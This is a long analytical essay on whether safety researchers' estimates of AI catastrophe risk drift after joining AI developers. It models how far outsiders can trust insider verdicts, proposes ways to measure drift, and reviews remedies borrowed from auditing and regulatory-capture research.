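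A safety researcher's situation differs from Cohen's because a developer and the outside world are not equally good places to learn about AI. Whatever her evidence seems to show, she has reason for confidence because she has seen more of it than outsiders have, and reason for doubt because the people she spends her days with may have influenced how she reads it. She isn't entitled to dismiss that doubt on the grounds that her colleagues are right about the risk.

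Vavova's rule doesn't determine how far the researcher should revise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she thinks it equally likely that evidence justified her whole drop from 30% to 10% and that it justified none of it. Averaging the two estimates gives 20%. But nobody has measured how likely each possibility is, and we can't work it out from the studies of auditors, supervisors and students.

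### Outsiders have friends too

An insider can reply that her critics are no better placed to judge. A critic who lives among people who expect disaster may lose standing by sounding hopeful, and he probably joined that circle partly because he already agreed with it. Leo Gao conceded that LessWrong distorts people's views too.

This is a good objection to treating the researcher's starting estimate as neutral. If she spent five years among pessimists before taking the job, she has an independent reason to doubt her earlier 30% as well as her later 10%. A critic who assumes that 30% is what she would believe without any influence overlooks the effect of her previous colleagues.

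It is a bad argument for 10%. If the evidence justifies 12%, her old friends misled her badly and her colleagues have mostly corrected the error. But if it justifies 27%, her colleagues have misled her far more than her friends did. Knowing that both groups are biased doesn't help her tell these cases apart. Taking the midpoint is no safer, because the two biases may not be equally strong.

Outsiders also belong to different communities. The academics in Field's survey were much less concerned about catastrophic risks than the safety researchers were. An insider who tells every critic that LessWrong is an echo chamber is therefore answering only the ones who spend their time there.

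### Expecting to change your mind

A researcher can also ask before she joins what she expects to believe afterwards. In a 1984 paper, *Belief and the Will*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed what he called the reflection principle. It concerns what a person should believe now, on the supposition that she will later hold a particular estimate:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

If the researcher supposes that in two years she will put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, then on that supposition she should put it at 10% now. She should treat her future self as a well-informed expert.

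It follows that her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The earlier example of a test for deceptive behavior shows how this works. She starts at 30% and thinks a model has a 40% chance of passing if catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if it is not. Overall, she expects a pass with a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68. A pass would take her to 17.6% and a failure to 56.3%. The average is

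0.68 × 17.6% + 0.32 × 56.3% = 30%

So she can rationally expect that her estimate will probably fall, but not that learning will lower it on average. A failure, though less likely, would raise it by enough to balance the likely fall. Carlsmith could therefore leave open the possibility of learning from his new colleagues without having to lower his estimate in advance.

Now suppose she expects her estimate to average 15% two years after joining. If that is because she thinks the company's private evidence is reassuring on balance, she should lower her estimate today, since it should already reflect what she expects that evidence to show. If she instead expects her colleagues to talk her down without good reason, she should stay at 30% and distrust the later 15%. If she expects some of each, with evidence that would justify only a fall to 25%, she should move to 25% now and treat the other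 ten points as expected drift.

Departures can produce a predictable fall without any drift. The average must include all her possible futures, even those in which she quits. If she would resign after a failed test, anyone who finds her still at the company after that test will hear her say 17.6%. She can predict this with certainty before she joins, even though she reasons perfectly in every case.

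### Ulysses and other bad prospects

Van Fraassen first defended his principle with an argument about betting. Suppose the researcher says 30% today but is certain she will say 15% in two years. By her own lights, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens is worth $30 now, so she should be willing to buy it at that price. Later she should be willing to sell it for $15. She loses $15 whatever happens. (Collecting on the ticket might have been difficult anyway.)

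Critics replied that she may be right to accept the loss. The philosopher David Christensen gave the example of someone about to take a drug that will convince her she can fly, who obviously shouldn't believe it beforehand. He also noted that a husband and wife with different opinions can lose money to a bookmaker in the same way, yet nobody thinks they must therefore agree. A person might also reasonably disagree with her future self.

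Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of these counterexamples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would temporarily put him out of his right mind. Van Fraassen restated the principle without the betting argument and in a form that also covers opinions too vague for a single number. This version requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. A researcher who says 30% now but expects to say between 5% and 20% later would violate it.

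*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes the original reflection principle as being about learning and other favorable changes in belief. Drift is an unfavorable change, so the principle gives a researcher no reason to defer to a later self who has drifted. In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), the philosopher R. A. Briggs goes further, arguing that someone who is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly, and only in response to true evidence, should defer to her future self completely, but someone who expects a distortion should correct for it.

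Suppose the researcher thinks, before joining, that if she ends up saying 10%, her evidence will on average justify 16%. Then her estimate before joining, conditional on her later saying 10%, should be 16%. The correction is simple arithmetic once she knows the size of the distortion, but she has to guess it. Her guess may be too high before she joins if her friends have warned her about the companies, and too low later if she has come to like her colleagues.

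### A former pessimist says "safe"

An outsider has to make a similar correction when listening to an insider. Suppose a developer announces that its next system is safe, and a journalist asks a researcher there whether this is true. The researcher used to be a well-known pessimist, so many people will take her answer seriously. The numbers in this example are invented.

If the system is safe, the insider says "safe" with a probability of 0.8. If it is not, she says "safe" with a probability of 0.1. Her "safe" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, in favor of safety. Someone who was 50% confident that the system was safe should move to 89%.

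Now suppose there is a 20% chance that she has drifted so far that she would say "safe" whatever the truth. The other 80% of the time, she judges as before:

- If the system is safe, she says "safe" with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84.
- If it is not safe, she says "safe" with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The ratio is now 0.84/0.28, or 3, so the same listener should move only to 75%. The insider's verdict is so much weaker because drift has nearly tripled how often she reassures people when the system isn't safe, while hardly changing how often she does so when it is.

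A warning from her, by contrast, should be taken just as seriously whether or not she has drifted. Without drift, she warns with a probability of 0.9 if the system is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe, a ratio of 4.5 in favor of danger. With drift, both probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.72 and 0.16, so the ratio is still 4.5. In this model, drift makes her less likely to warn but never creates a warning. In either case, a warning would lower the listener's confidence in the system's safety from 50% to 18%.

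### Why five insiders may be worth less than one

If five such researchers judge independently and none of them has drifted, their unanimous "safe" has a ratio of 8⁵, or 32,768. If each has a separate 20% chance of having drifted, the ratio is still 3⁵, or 243. But colleagues at one company share a social setting, so drift may affect all of them or none. With a single 20% chance that covers the whole group:

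- If the system is safe, all five say "safe" with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8⁵ = 0.462.
- If it is not safe, all five say "safe" with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ = 0.200.

The ratio is about 2.3, lower than the 3 for a single insider. Five undrifted researchers would all call a safe system safe only about a third of the time, because each of them wrongly judges a safe system unsafe one time in five. Complete agreement is therefore partly evidence that the group has drifted.

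No number of unanimous insiders can push the ratio above 5. If the system is dangerous, shared drift alone makes them all say "safe" at least 20% of the time. If it is safe, they can't all say so more than 100% of the time, and 1/0.2 is 5. The likelihood ratios depend heavily on the chance of drift:

| Chance of drift | One insider says "safe" | Five say "safe", shared drift | Ceiling for any number |
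|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 32,768 | None |
| 5% | 5.6 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Even a 5% chance of shared drift removes almost all the extra value of asking five people. The figure of 32,768 was unrealistic even without drift, because the five would have read many of the same test results and so would partly be counting the same evidence more than once.

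### The assumptions that matter most

Unanimity has little value here mainly because drift is assumed to be all or nothing. Under that assumption, one dissenter would prove that the group had not drifted. Four verdicts of "safe" and one warning would then have a ratio of about 910, making them far more reassuring than five verdicts of "safe". Few people would believe that about a real team.

Shared drift gives more sensible results if it is milder. Suppose its probability is still 20%, but it raises each researcher's chance of saying "safe" to 0.9 if the system is safe and to 0.5 if it is not. One insider's "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, five unanimous "safe" verdicts have a ratio of about 61, and a four-to-one split in favor of "safe" has a ratio of about 12. Asking more people is worthwhile again, because even a drifted researcher has an even chance of noticing that the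 system is dangerous. So an outsider needs to know how strongly drift affects people as well as how common it is.

An insider's warning keeps its full value as evidence only if drift always runs towards reassurance. A developer whose staff talk about "crunch time", as Jacob Coxon reported of Anthropic, might push some people towards alarm, and so might a circle of pessimists outside the companies. If a setting turns 20% of "safe" verdicts into warnings, the ratio for a warning falls from 4.5 to about 2.6 (0.92/0.36), while the ratio for a "safe" verdict stays at 8. This supports the insiders' complaint about their critics, because alarm from an anxious community should be discounted for the same reason as reassurance from a calm company. The most informative verdicts are those that go against the speaker's surroundings. When a former pessimist says "safe" after years among calm colleagues,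 her verdict agrees with her surroundings and is therefore less informative.

The model also gives drift the same probability whether or not the system is dangerous, but obvious danger might make people give up a comfortable view. If the chance of drift is 20% when the system is safe and 10% when it is dangerous, one insider's "safe" has a ratio of 4.4 instead of 3. Danger might instead make drift more likely, by giving a team more bad news to explain away. If the chance of drift stays at 20% when the system is safe but rises to 30% when it is dangerous, the ratio is 2.3.

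The value of a researcher's verdict also depends on how well she can judge the question. An error rate of one in ten might be plausible for a narrow question about a model she has tested for months, but it looks very optimistic for predicting how a system smarter than its makers would behave. If she would wrongly say "safe" 30% of the time even without drift, her verdict has a ratio of only 2.7, and drift lowers it to 1.9. Drift does less damage on such a hard question because her verdict would be weak evidence even without it.

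The same arithmetic would apply if the researcher said "safe" regardless of the truth because she feared her manager or hoped her shares would rise. A listener can therefore discount her verdict without knowing which of these influences affected it.

A journalist also needs to know who has left. Suppose one of five researchers thought the system was dangerous and resigned last month. The four who remain all tell the journalist that it is safe. With the milder kind of drift, their answers have a ratio of about 36. Including the departed colleague's warning lowers it to about 12.

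## Whether drift could be detected

An insider's assurance that a system is safe is less reliable if drift is common, and nobody has measured how common it is at any AI developer. The simplest way to try would be to ask safety researchers how far their risk estimates have moved since they joined, and why, but people answer both questions inaccurately.

### Asking the researcher herself

In 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on how well people remember their own opinions. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they first asked high school students about several social issues, including whether busing children to other schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in small groups with others who had started with similar views. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenters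 and argued skillfully for the other side.

Many students changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers as accurately as they could, and reminded them that the experimenters still had the questionnaires. The students remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. Students who had not been through a discussion remembered their answers well. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) mentions an earlier experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell with a similar result.

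In a 1986 article, the political scientist Gregory Markus found the same thing over a much longer period. In 1973, interviewers had asked a group of Americans for their views on political issues. In 1982, interviewers asked the same people for their current views and the views they had held in 1973. Their memories were closer to their 1982 views than to the answers they had given in 1973.

A researcher whose estimate has fallen from 30% to 10% may therefore remember starting at about 15%. That error would hide both honest learning and drift, so her belief that she has hardly moved is weak evidence against either. The experiments concerned general opinions, and someone who has defended a particular number in public will probably remember it better. But most safety researchers have no written estimate to check their memory against.

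Even if she remembers the 30%, she has to work out what changed it. Emily Pronin and colleagues (2002) found that most people considered themselves less prone than average to various biases. In a second study, people who had rated themselves as better than their peers read a description of the bias that leads people to do this, and most still maintained that their ratings were accurate or too modest. In 2007, Pronin and two other colleagues reported that people also saw themselves as less conforming than others, partly because they judged others by their behavior but looked inward when judging themselves.

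A researcher who asks herself whether she wants to please her colleagues will probably find only thoughts about test results. She can then sincerely report that test results changed her mind. Her critics are no more reliable, because people who readily see bias in others will sometimes see it where there is none.

### What would count as proof

Anyone trying to show that an industry has captured its regulator faces a similar problem. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that contains Kwak's chapter, that people infer capture far too easily. They compare this to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The police have good reason to investigate the son, but that evidence isn't enough to convict him.

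Carpenter and Moss set a three-part standard for anyone who alleges capture. The person should state what the public interest was in a way that others could disprove, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may miss real cases, but they consider false diagnoses far more common. They think the regulation of American airlines in the 1970s probably comes closest to meeting the standard, though they have doubts even about that case.

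Belief drift would not meet the requirement of intent, because colleagues can influence one another without anyone planning it. The rest of the standard still applies if the public interest is replaced with the estimate that the evidence warrants, but that estimate is harder to determine. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging regulators against the laws that Congress has passed, whereas no law specifies the right probability of an AI catastrophe.

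Kwak agrees that his own theory is hard to test. He writes that experiments can separate people's motives in psychology and economics but are unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. In a 2016 blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, he completely concedes "the identification problem", the difficulty of showing which of several causes produced a result. He points out that it is hard to get data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

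Kwak thought some internal emails at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came closer to proof. The journalist Jesse Eisinger had just reported how the SEC decided whom to charge over ABACUS, a mortgage investment from Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. Kwak takes an email from the head of the investigating team as a sign of sympathy for the whole class of people the SEC prosecutes, as "good people who have done one bad thing". In another email, Kidney warned of the risk "that we adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures".

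The emails are better evidence than an interview years later, because the lawyers wrote them to one another during the case. They show how at least one official regarded defendants, but not whether he got that attitude from contact with bankers, since he may have held it since law school. Kwak also says he can't judge whether the SEC could have won the broader case. An AI developer's internal messages might similarly show a researcher describing outside critics as naive, but without a record of her views from before she joined, nobody could tell whether the job had changed them.

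Cary Coglianese writes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that whether people see capture depends partly on what they assume would have happened otherwise. For a safety researcher, the comparison is with what she would believe today if she had never taken the job. Nobody can observe this, but the beliefs of similar people who did not take the job can give some idea of it.

### Before the first day

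A workable study would have to begin before researchers start the job. An organization outside the companies could ask everyone who applies for a safety job at a developer to estimate the probability of a few precisely defined harms and explain their reasoning. It would keep the answers hidden from both the company and the public.

With sealed answers, nobody has to rely on memory. They also put less pressure on people to stay consistent than public statements do. Joe Carlsmith and Paul Christiano had both published numerical estimates of the danger years before taking up their current roles, and either might find it awkward to revise his in public. It also helps to collect estimates when people apply, because nobody knows yet who will get a job, and candidates haven't spent a day interviewing with people they hope to impress.

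Applicants should also write down what evidence would change their minds, and by how much. Suppose the researcher who starts at 30% writes that a pass on the test for deceptive behavior would halve her odds of catastrophe. Two years later she has seen one pass and puts the risk at 10%. By her earlier standard, that pass justifies a fall only to 17.6%, so she has to explain the rest. She may have a good explanation, perhaps a kind of evidence she hadn't thought of. But her colleagues can't have influenced the weight she originally gave the test, because she recorded it before she met them.

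The organizers would then ask the researcher the same questions in the same words every few months. Fixed definitions make it less likely that her estimate falls only because she has started to read the question more narrowly. The timing of a drop can also suggest its cause. If her estimate drops from 28% to 18% in the month when an important result arrives, the result is a plausible cause. A slow decline with no single important result looks more like social influence, though it might also come from many small pieces of good news.

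### People who nearly joined

Her estimate might have fallen over the same two years if she had stayed at a university, because everyone saw the same new models and read the same news. Researchers can check this by comparing people who joined the company with candidates who narrowly missed an offer. Those candidates wanted the same job and nearly got it, so they should be more like the people who joined than a random sample of AI researchers would be. If both groups' estimates fall from 30% to 20%, something outside the company probably explains the change.

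Comparing new employees with rejected applicants could mislead, because people who were turned down may decide that the company is reckless. That would raise their risk estimates and make the new employees look as if they had drifted. People who declined an offer have no such grievance, but some of them will have declined because they were already unusually worried or became so during the interviews. It would be reassuring if both comparisons gave roughly the same answer, since disappointment at being rejected can explain only the first.

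Many of the unsuccessful candidates will also find work at a rival developer. Keeping them in the comparison is safer than dropping them, because those left would be unlike the people who joined. They may, for example, have lost interest in working for any AI company. Keeping them in does make the measured difference between the groups smaller. If 40% of the unsuccessful candidates join a rival and change as the company's own recruits do, a true effect of 0.3 in log-odds appears as 0.18.

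The organizers would have to keep surveying researchers after they leave the company, to rule out selection and attrition. If a researcher's risk estimate fell during the job and rose again afterwards, with no new evidence of danger, colleagues had probably been holding it down. If it stayed low, the cause could still be drift, since the Bennington students mostly kept the views they had acquired at college.

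### How many researchers it would take

The number of people needed depends on how large a difference the organizers want to detect and how much individuals vary. Suppose that people's changes in log-odds over two years have a standard deviation of 1. This is another invented figure, since nobody has collected the data. If the organizers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between the groups, and no more than a 5% chance of finding one when none exists, they need:

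people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / difference² ≈ 15.7 / difference²

The middle column of the table shows the estimate that someone who started at 30% would end up with for each difference, if the comparison group stays at 30%.

| Difference between groups in log-odds | Estimate after joining | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 27% | about 800 |
| 0.3 | 24% | about 175 |
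| 0.5 | 21% | about 63 |
| 1 | 14% | about 16 |

Schwardmann and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 among debaters. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect in a field as small as AI safety, though an effect of 1 would show up in a study of 32 people. A small study could therefore rule out the most dramatic claims about AI developers but could miss a good deal of drift. If it found no significant difference, a company could not fairly claim that its staff's judgment was unaffected.

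Adding people to the comparison group helps only up to a point. With 50 people who join and 50 who don't, the smallest difference the organizers could reliably detect is 0.56. Even with thousands who don't join, it would still be 0.40, because the average for the 50 who join would be no more precise.

Asking each person more often is easier than recruiting more people. Suppose half of the variance in people's changes is noise, because someone who says 30% on Monday might say 22% on Thursday. Averaging three answers at the start and three at the end, each taken on a different day, would remove two-thirds of that noise and reduce the number of people needed per group from 175 to about 117. Detecting the diluted effect of 0.18 with single answers would require about 485 per group.

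The average can also hide drift in opposite directions. If writing safety cases makes some researchers calmer while looking for failures makes others more alarmed, the two effects could cancel out. To detect this, the organizers would need to record what each person works on and whom they spend time with. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 pieces of research, proposes 33 behavioral indicators that could help, grouped under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. They were designed for regulators and would need adapting, since a high score for closeness to the industry means little for someone who works in it.

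### An effect of joining is not yet drift

If the study succeeded and showed that joining a developer lowers researchers' estimates by 0.5 in log-odds on average, critics would call this proof of cognitive capture, and the company would say that its staff had seen reassuring evidence. The comparison can't settle the argument, because the people who joined gained both new colleagues and new information.

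A developer could separate these by randomly assigning newcomers who are equally suited to two teams. If both teams can see the same internal results but one is much calmer than the other, and newcomers' views end up closer to those of the team they joined, the shared results can't explain the difference. The teams' arguments might, since a newcomer may hear a good argument on one team that nobody makes on the other. This experiment would still be the closest a company could come to the college roommate study.

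The organizers could also ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year or so, such as whether a company will report that one of its models gained unauthorized access to an outside system. This would test Leo Gao's claim that company staff underpredict both progress and alarming failures. A long series of forecasts would be more informative than a single surprise. Kwak, writing about financial regulation, illustrates how little one outcome proves with the example of a football team that may have been right to gamble on a short run even though it failed.

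Suppose insiders give a 10% chance to each of 40 possible failures, so they expect four, and eight occur. If the events are independent and 10% was right for each, eight or more would occur only about 4% of the time. But AI failures are often related. One flaw in how a company isolates its models during testing could cause five of the eight, and those five would then reflect a single mistake by the insiders.

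Overall forecasting accuracy would be a misleading measure of drift. Insiders know about delayed launches and unpublished test results, so they might beat outsiders on most questions even if their colleagues had made them too calm. Stronger evidence would be that insiders consistently predicted too few bad events, and that this error grew the longer they had worked there. Even then, insiders who are too optimistic about next year's security failures may not be too optimistic about extinction, and no forecasting contest could score predictions about extinction in time to be useful.

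### Movement and uncertainty

Another test doesn't require an outside view of what the evidence warrants. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that people who change their minds rationally should, on average, become more certain. They measure uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the probability a person assigns to a claim. This is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the person's estimate and summing the squares. If the person follows Bayes' rule, their expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty.

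In the earlier test for deceptive behavior, the researcher starts at 30%, so her uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her estimate falls to 17.6% if the model passes and rises to 56.3% if it fails.

| Result | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 68% | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Fail | 32% | 0.069 | −0.036 |
| Weighted average | | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Neither result gives equal numbers by itself. After a pass, her uncertainty has fallen by much more than she has moved, and after a failure she is less certain than before. Only the averages match. They always match, because for any step from an estimate p to a new estimate p′:

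movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Under the reflection principle, a rational person expects her next estimate to equal her current one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Now suppose that her estimate falls from 30% to 10% in ten steps of two percentage points. Her movement is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004, while her uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.12. Her movement is about a thirtieth of what one would expect on average for that reduction, which looks like a clear case of someone drifting gradually toward a conclusion.

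A steady decline in a researcher's estimate of catastrophe doesn't prove irrational drift, because a rational person's estimate can easily fall the same way. Suppose she starts at 30% and is waiting for a warning sign that could appear in any of the next ten months, but only if catastrophe is coming. Each quiet month lowers her estimate by two points, and a warning would raise it to 100%. Her estimates are rational only if the possible jump balances the small declines on average, which requires a 22% chance of a warning over the ten months. She therefore has a 78% chance of seeing no warning and falling steadily to 10%.

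Augenblick and Rabin note that no single series of very small changes in belief can fail their test. A single person can fail it by changing her mind too much. For example, a rational person who starts at 50% would make about thirty swings of 30 percentage points at most 5% of the time. They advise using the standard version of the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take 750 slides like the researcher's.

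Collecting 750 falling estimates would not solve the problem, because AI researchers are all estimating the same future. If 100 people were each waiting for a warning about a different, unrelated danger, the chance that all their estimates would slide quietly from 30% to 10% would be about one in 80 billion, so if that happened, something would be badly wrong. If all 100 were waiting for the same warning, the chance would still be 78%, and their average would contain hardly more information than one person's estimate.

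The test works better on large numbers of separate questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The short-term questions in a study of safety researchers would also suit the test if they covered many unrelated events.

Failing the test still wouldn't point to colleagues as the cause. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most of what a safety researcher sees in an ordinary week is probably weak evidence, so she could fail the test by overreacting to it. She could also look like she was drifting if her old friends had left her with an estimate that was much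 too high, because honest learning would tend to bring it down.

A variant that Augenblick and Rabin mention is probably more useful for detecting drift. It checks whether people move toward a particular known value, which here would be the average estimate of the researcher's team. A rational researcher who knows what her teammates think has already taken it into account, so the gap between their view and hers shouldn't predict how her estimate changes next. In DeGroot's model the gap does predict this, because her estimate moves a little closer to theirs every week. It also matters less that the researchers all face the same future events if the study covers both calm and worried teams. A quiet year might lower everyone's estimate, but it would not by itself lower estimates on calm teams and raise them on worried ones.

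These calculations need fairly exact answers, but people tend to give round numbers. If the researcher's private estimate fell two points at a time but she always rounded to the nearest ten, the organizers would see two sudden drops of ten points. Her recorded movement would be 0.02, five times the true figure, and the organizers might look for two events that never happened.

### Secrets, careful answers and the effect of being asked

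The most direct way to tell learning from drift would be to look at the evidence that changed her mind, but her employer will usually want to keep it confidential. A reviewer with access to the company's results could read her sealed reasons and the relevant evidence and, without being told how far her estimate moved, judge how far it should have. Several reviewers doing this separately would probably give very different answers, but if nearly all of them thought the evidence justified a smaller fall than hers, that would be better evidence of drift than anyone has had so far.

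Finding unbiased reviewers might be difficult. Carpenter writes in his ProMarket essay that too few qualified people could measure capture without bias, even at universities, which increasingly depend on companies and governments for support. Researchers who study an AI developer would depend on it at least for access. The terms of the review would matter as much as who conducted it. If the company could veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's review, outsiders would not know how many less flattering studies had gone unpublished.

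An employee may also answer more cautiously than an applicant. Before joining, she risks nothing by writing 30%. Afterwards, she may worry that a manager will see her answer or that a lawyer will use it in court. If she writes 20% while still believing 30%, the study will record drift even though her belief hasn't changed. The organizers could ask both what she believes and what she would be willing to say in public. A growing gap between the two answers would at least show that she was still distinguishing them.

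An old survey technique offers stronger protection. Each person privately flips a coin before answering whether her estimate is above 20%. She answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes regardless if it lands tails. Nobody can hold a yes against her, but the organizers can still work out the true share. If 65% say yes, 50 points of that come from the coin, and the other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is 30%. However, the study would need more than four times as many people for the same precision, and it could no longer follow one person's estimate over time.

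Taking part in the survey might also change what people believe. A researcher who writes down an estimate of 30% and her reasons for it gives herself an anchor, like the one in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, and questions every few months remind her of it. She may drift less than a colleague who never took part. The study would then understate drift among non-participants, and a company might wrongly conclude that its staff were safe from an influence that the survey had weakened only in those who took part.

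The organizers could check whether the early questions affect later answers by waiting two years before asking a random half of the applicants anything. If the two halves then gave similar estimates on average, the early questions probably had little effect. But estimates vary more from person to person than changes in estimates do. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 390 new employees in each half.

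## What might limit drift

Nobody has yet measured how much safety researchers' beliefs drift after they join AI developers, so anyone who wants to limit the drift has to choose precautions without knowing how large the problem is. Other occupations have tried several precautions, but each addresses only part of the process, such as the influence of friendships or a gradual shift in standards, and some would have greater drawbacks in AI than they do in banking.

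### Moving overseers on

Rotation limits how long an overseer spends with the same people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants to seven years at one site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. Under US rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over after five years and stay off that company's audit for five more. The European Union allows a partner seven years and generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten.

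The best evidence on whether rotation helps comes from auditing, and the studies disagree. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that Australian partners who had audited a struggling company for many years were less likely to warn that it might fail. In Taiwan, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation the longer the same partner had audited them. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used American regulators' data and found, on average, no decline in audit quality during a partner's term and little benefit from bringing in a new one. Audit teams worked more hours at the start of a term than at the end, so rotation adds work. But American partners have to leave a client after five years, so the data can't show what would happen if they stayed for fifteen.

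Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors made more corrections to a company's accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The departing partner may check more carefully because someone else is about to see the work. A developer could get some of this benefit without moving anyone by telling a safety team that another team will repeat its assessment next year.

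The effect of replacing an overseer also depends on who takes over. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed much of the gap to the weight each agency gave to the local economy, and found no support for the idea that supervisors were seeking jobs in banking. If agencies pass on their own habits to their staff, replacing one overseer with another from the same agency may change very little.

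People who work in finance often want regulators to stay in their jobs rather than rotate. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (Cherry and Dannhauser, 2016) reports that the regulators, chief executives and compliance officers interviewed supported higher pay to keep agency staff for longer, and that most thought more contact between regulators and firms led to better regulation. The interviewees know the work well, but many came from the firms that would benefit from capture, and a captured regulator would probably give the same answers.

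A developer can't rotate a safety researcher out of the company without losing her. It can move her to another safety team, but that would separate her from particular friends, not from the company's vocabulary or her sense of belonging there. The developer would also lose some of her knowledge of how a particular model behaves, which few people elsewhere could replace.

### Conditions written before the first day

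A researcher can guard against her standards shifting by writing down, before she joins, which events would change her mind or make her leave. Registration of medical trials works in a similar way, because scientists must name the outcome they are looking for before they see the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large American heart-disease trials from before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Ordinary care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show. But registration probably explains part of the drop, because scientists could no longer choose the most favorable outcome after seeing the data.

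Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance her new employer is careless. She lists some warning events, such as the company releasing a model after its own testers have asked for more time, and judges each to be four times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one. If two independent events happen, her estimate should rise to 80%. But if a friendly colleague explains each event to her and she then judges it only 1.3 times as likely at a careless company, her estimate rises to only about 30%. If she has written "I will leave after two of these", she at least has to notice that she is breaking her own rule by staying.

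The condition has to describe something other people could observe. "If the company stops taking safety seriously" gives no protection, because her idea of seriousness can drift along with her other beliefs. "If my estimate goes above 50%" gives no protection either, because it relies on the judgment she is worried about.

A researcher who writes down conditions for resigning does so when she knows least about the company. If a condition is later met, a colleague's explanation for it may be correct, and she would then be wrong to resign. She could instead agree to explain herself to a named outsider before overruling a condition. Resignation also has a drawback for everyone else, because if only worried researchers bind themselves to leave, the people who remain will be less worried on average.

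### Keeping company with critics

Joe Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who disagree about AI, which directly affects whose opinions a researcher hears. In the earlier model, a researcher moves 2% of the way toward her colleagues' estimate of 5% each week. To hold her at 30%, old friends who say 50% would have to pull her about 5% of the way toward their estimate each week, two and a half times as hard as everyone at work. Meeting them for dinner once a month is unlikely to be enough.

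It is also not obvious that her friends should hold her at 30%. If she has learned something reassuring, pulling her back to that figure keeps her from the truth. Contact with critics is more useful if they ask what changed her mind and whether her reasons would have convinced her two years ago. To do this, the critics must know the subject well and be willing to hear that they are wrong.

Financial regulators face a similar problem. *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari, 2012) collects proposals to bring consumer groups and other outsiders into discussions that banks dominate. In the foreword, Robert Jenkins, who then chaired the British investment industry's trade association, recalls that bankers went to Downing Street in 2008 to advise the government on a problem they had largely created, with almost nobody to give another view. Neither the proposals nor Jenkins's account measures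 whether contact with a wider range of people changes what officials believe.

Confidentiality makes such contact harder, and perhaps risky, for researchers at an AI developer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, the researchers' colleagues may now hesitate to discuss their doubts with outsiders.

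### Appointing someone to disagree

A team can also appoint one of its members to argue against its views. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge the conclusions of its other analysts. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise. Appointing a formal dissenter doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the dissent, though one failure doesn't show that the unit was useless.

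Experiments suggest that role-played disagreement is less useful than sincere disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions, even when compared with a devil's advocate who privately held the assigned view, so the difference came partly from the others knowing that it was a role. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. If the same happened on a safety team, the exercise could leave everyone calmer and convinced that they had considered the alternative.

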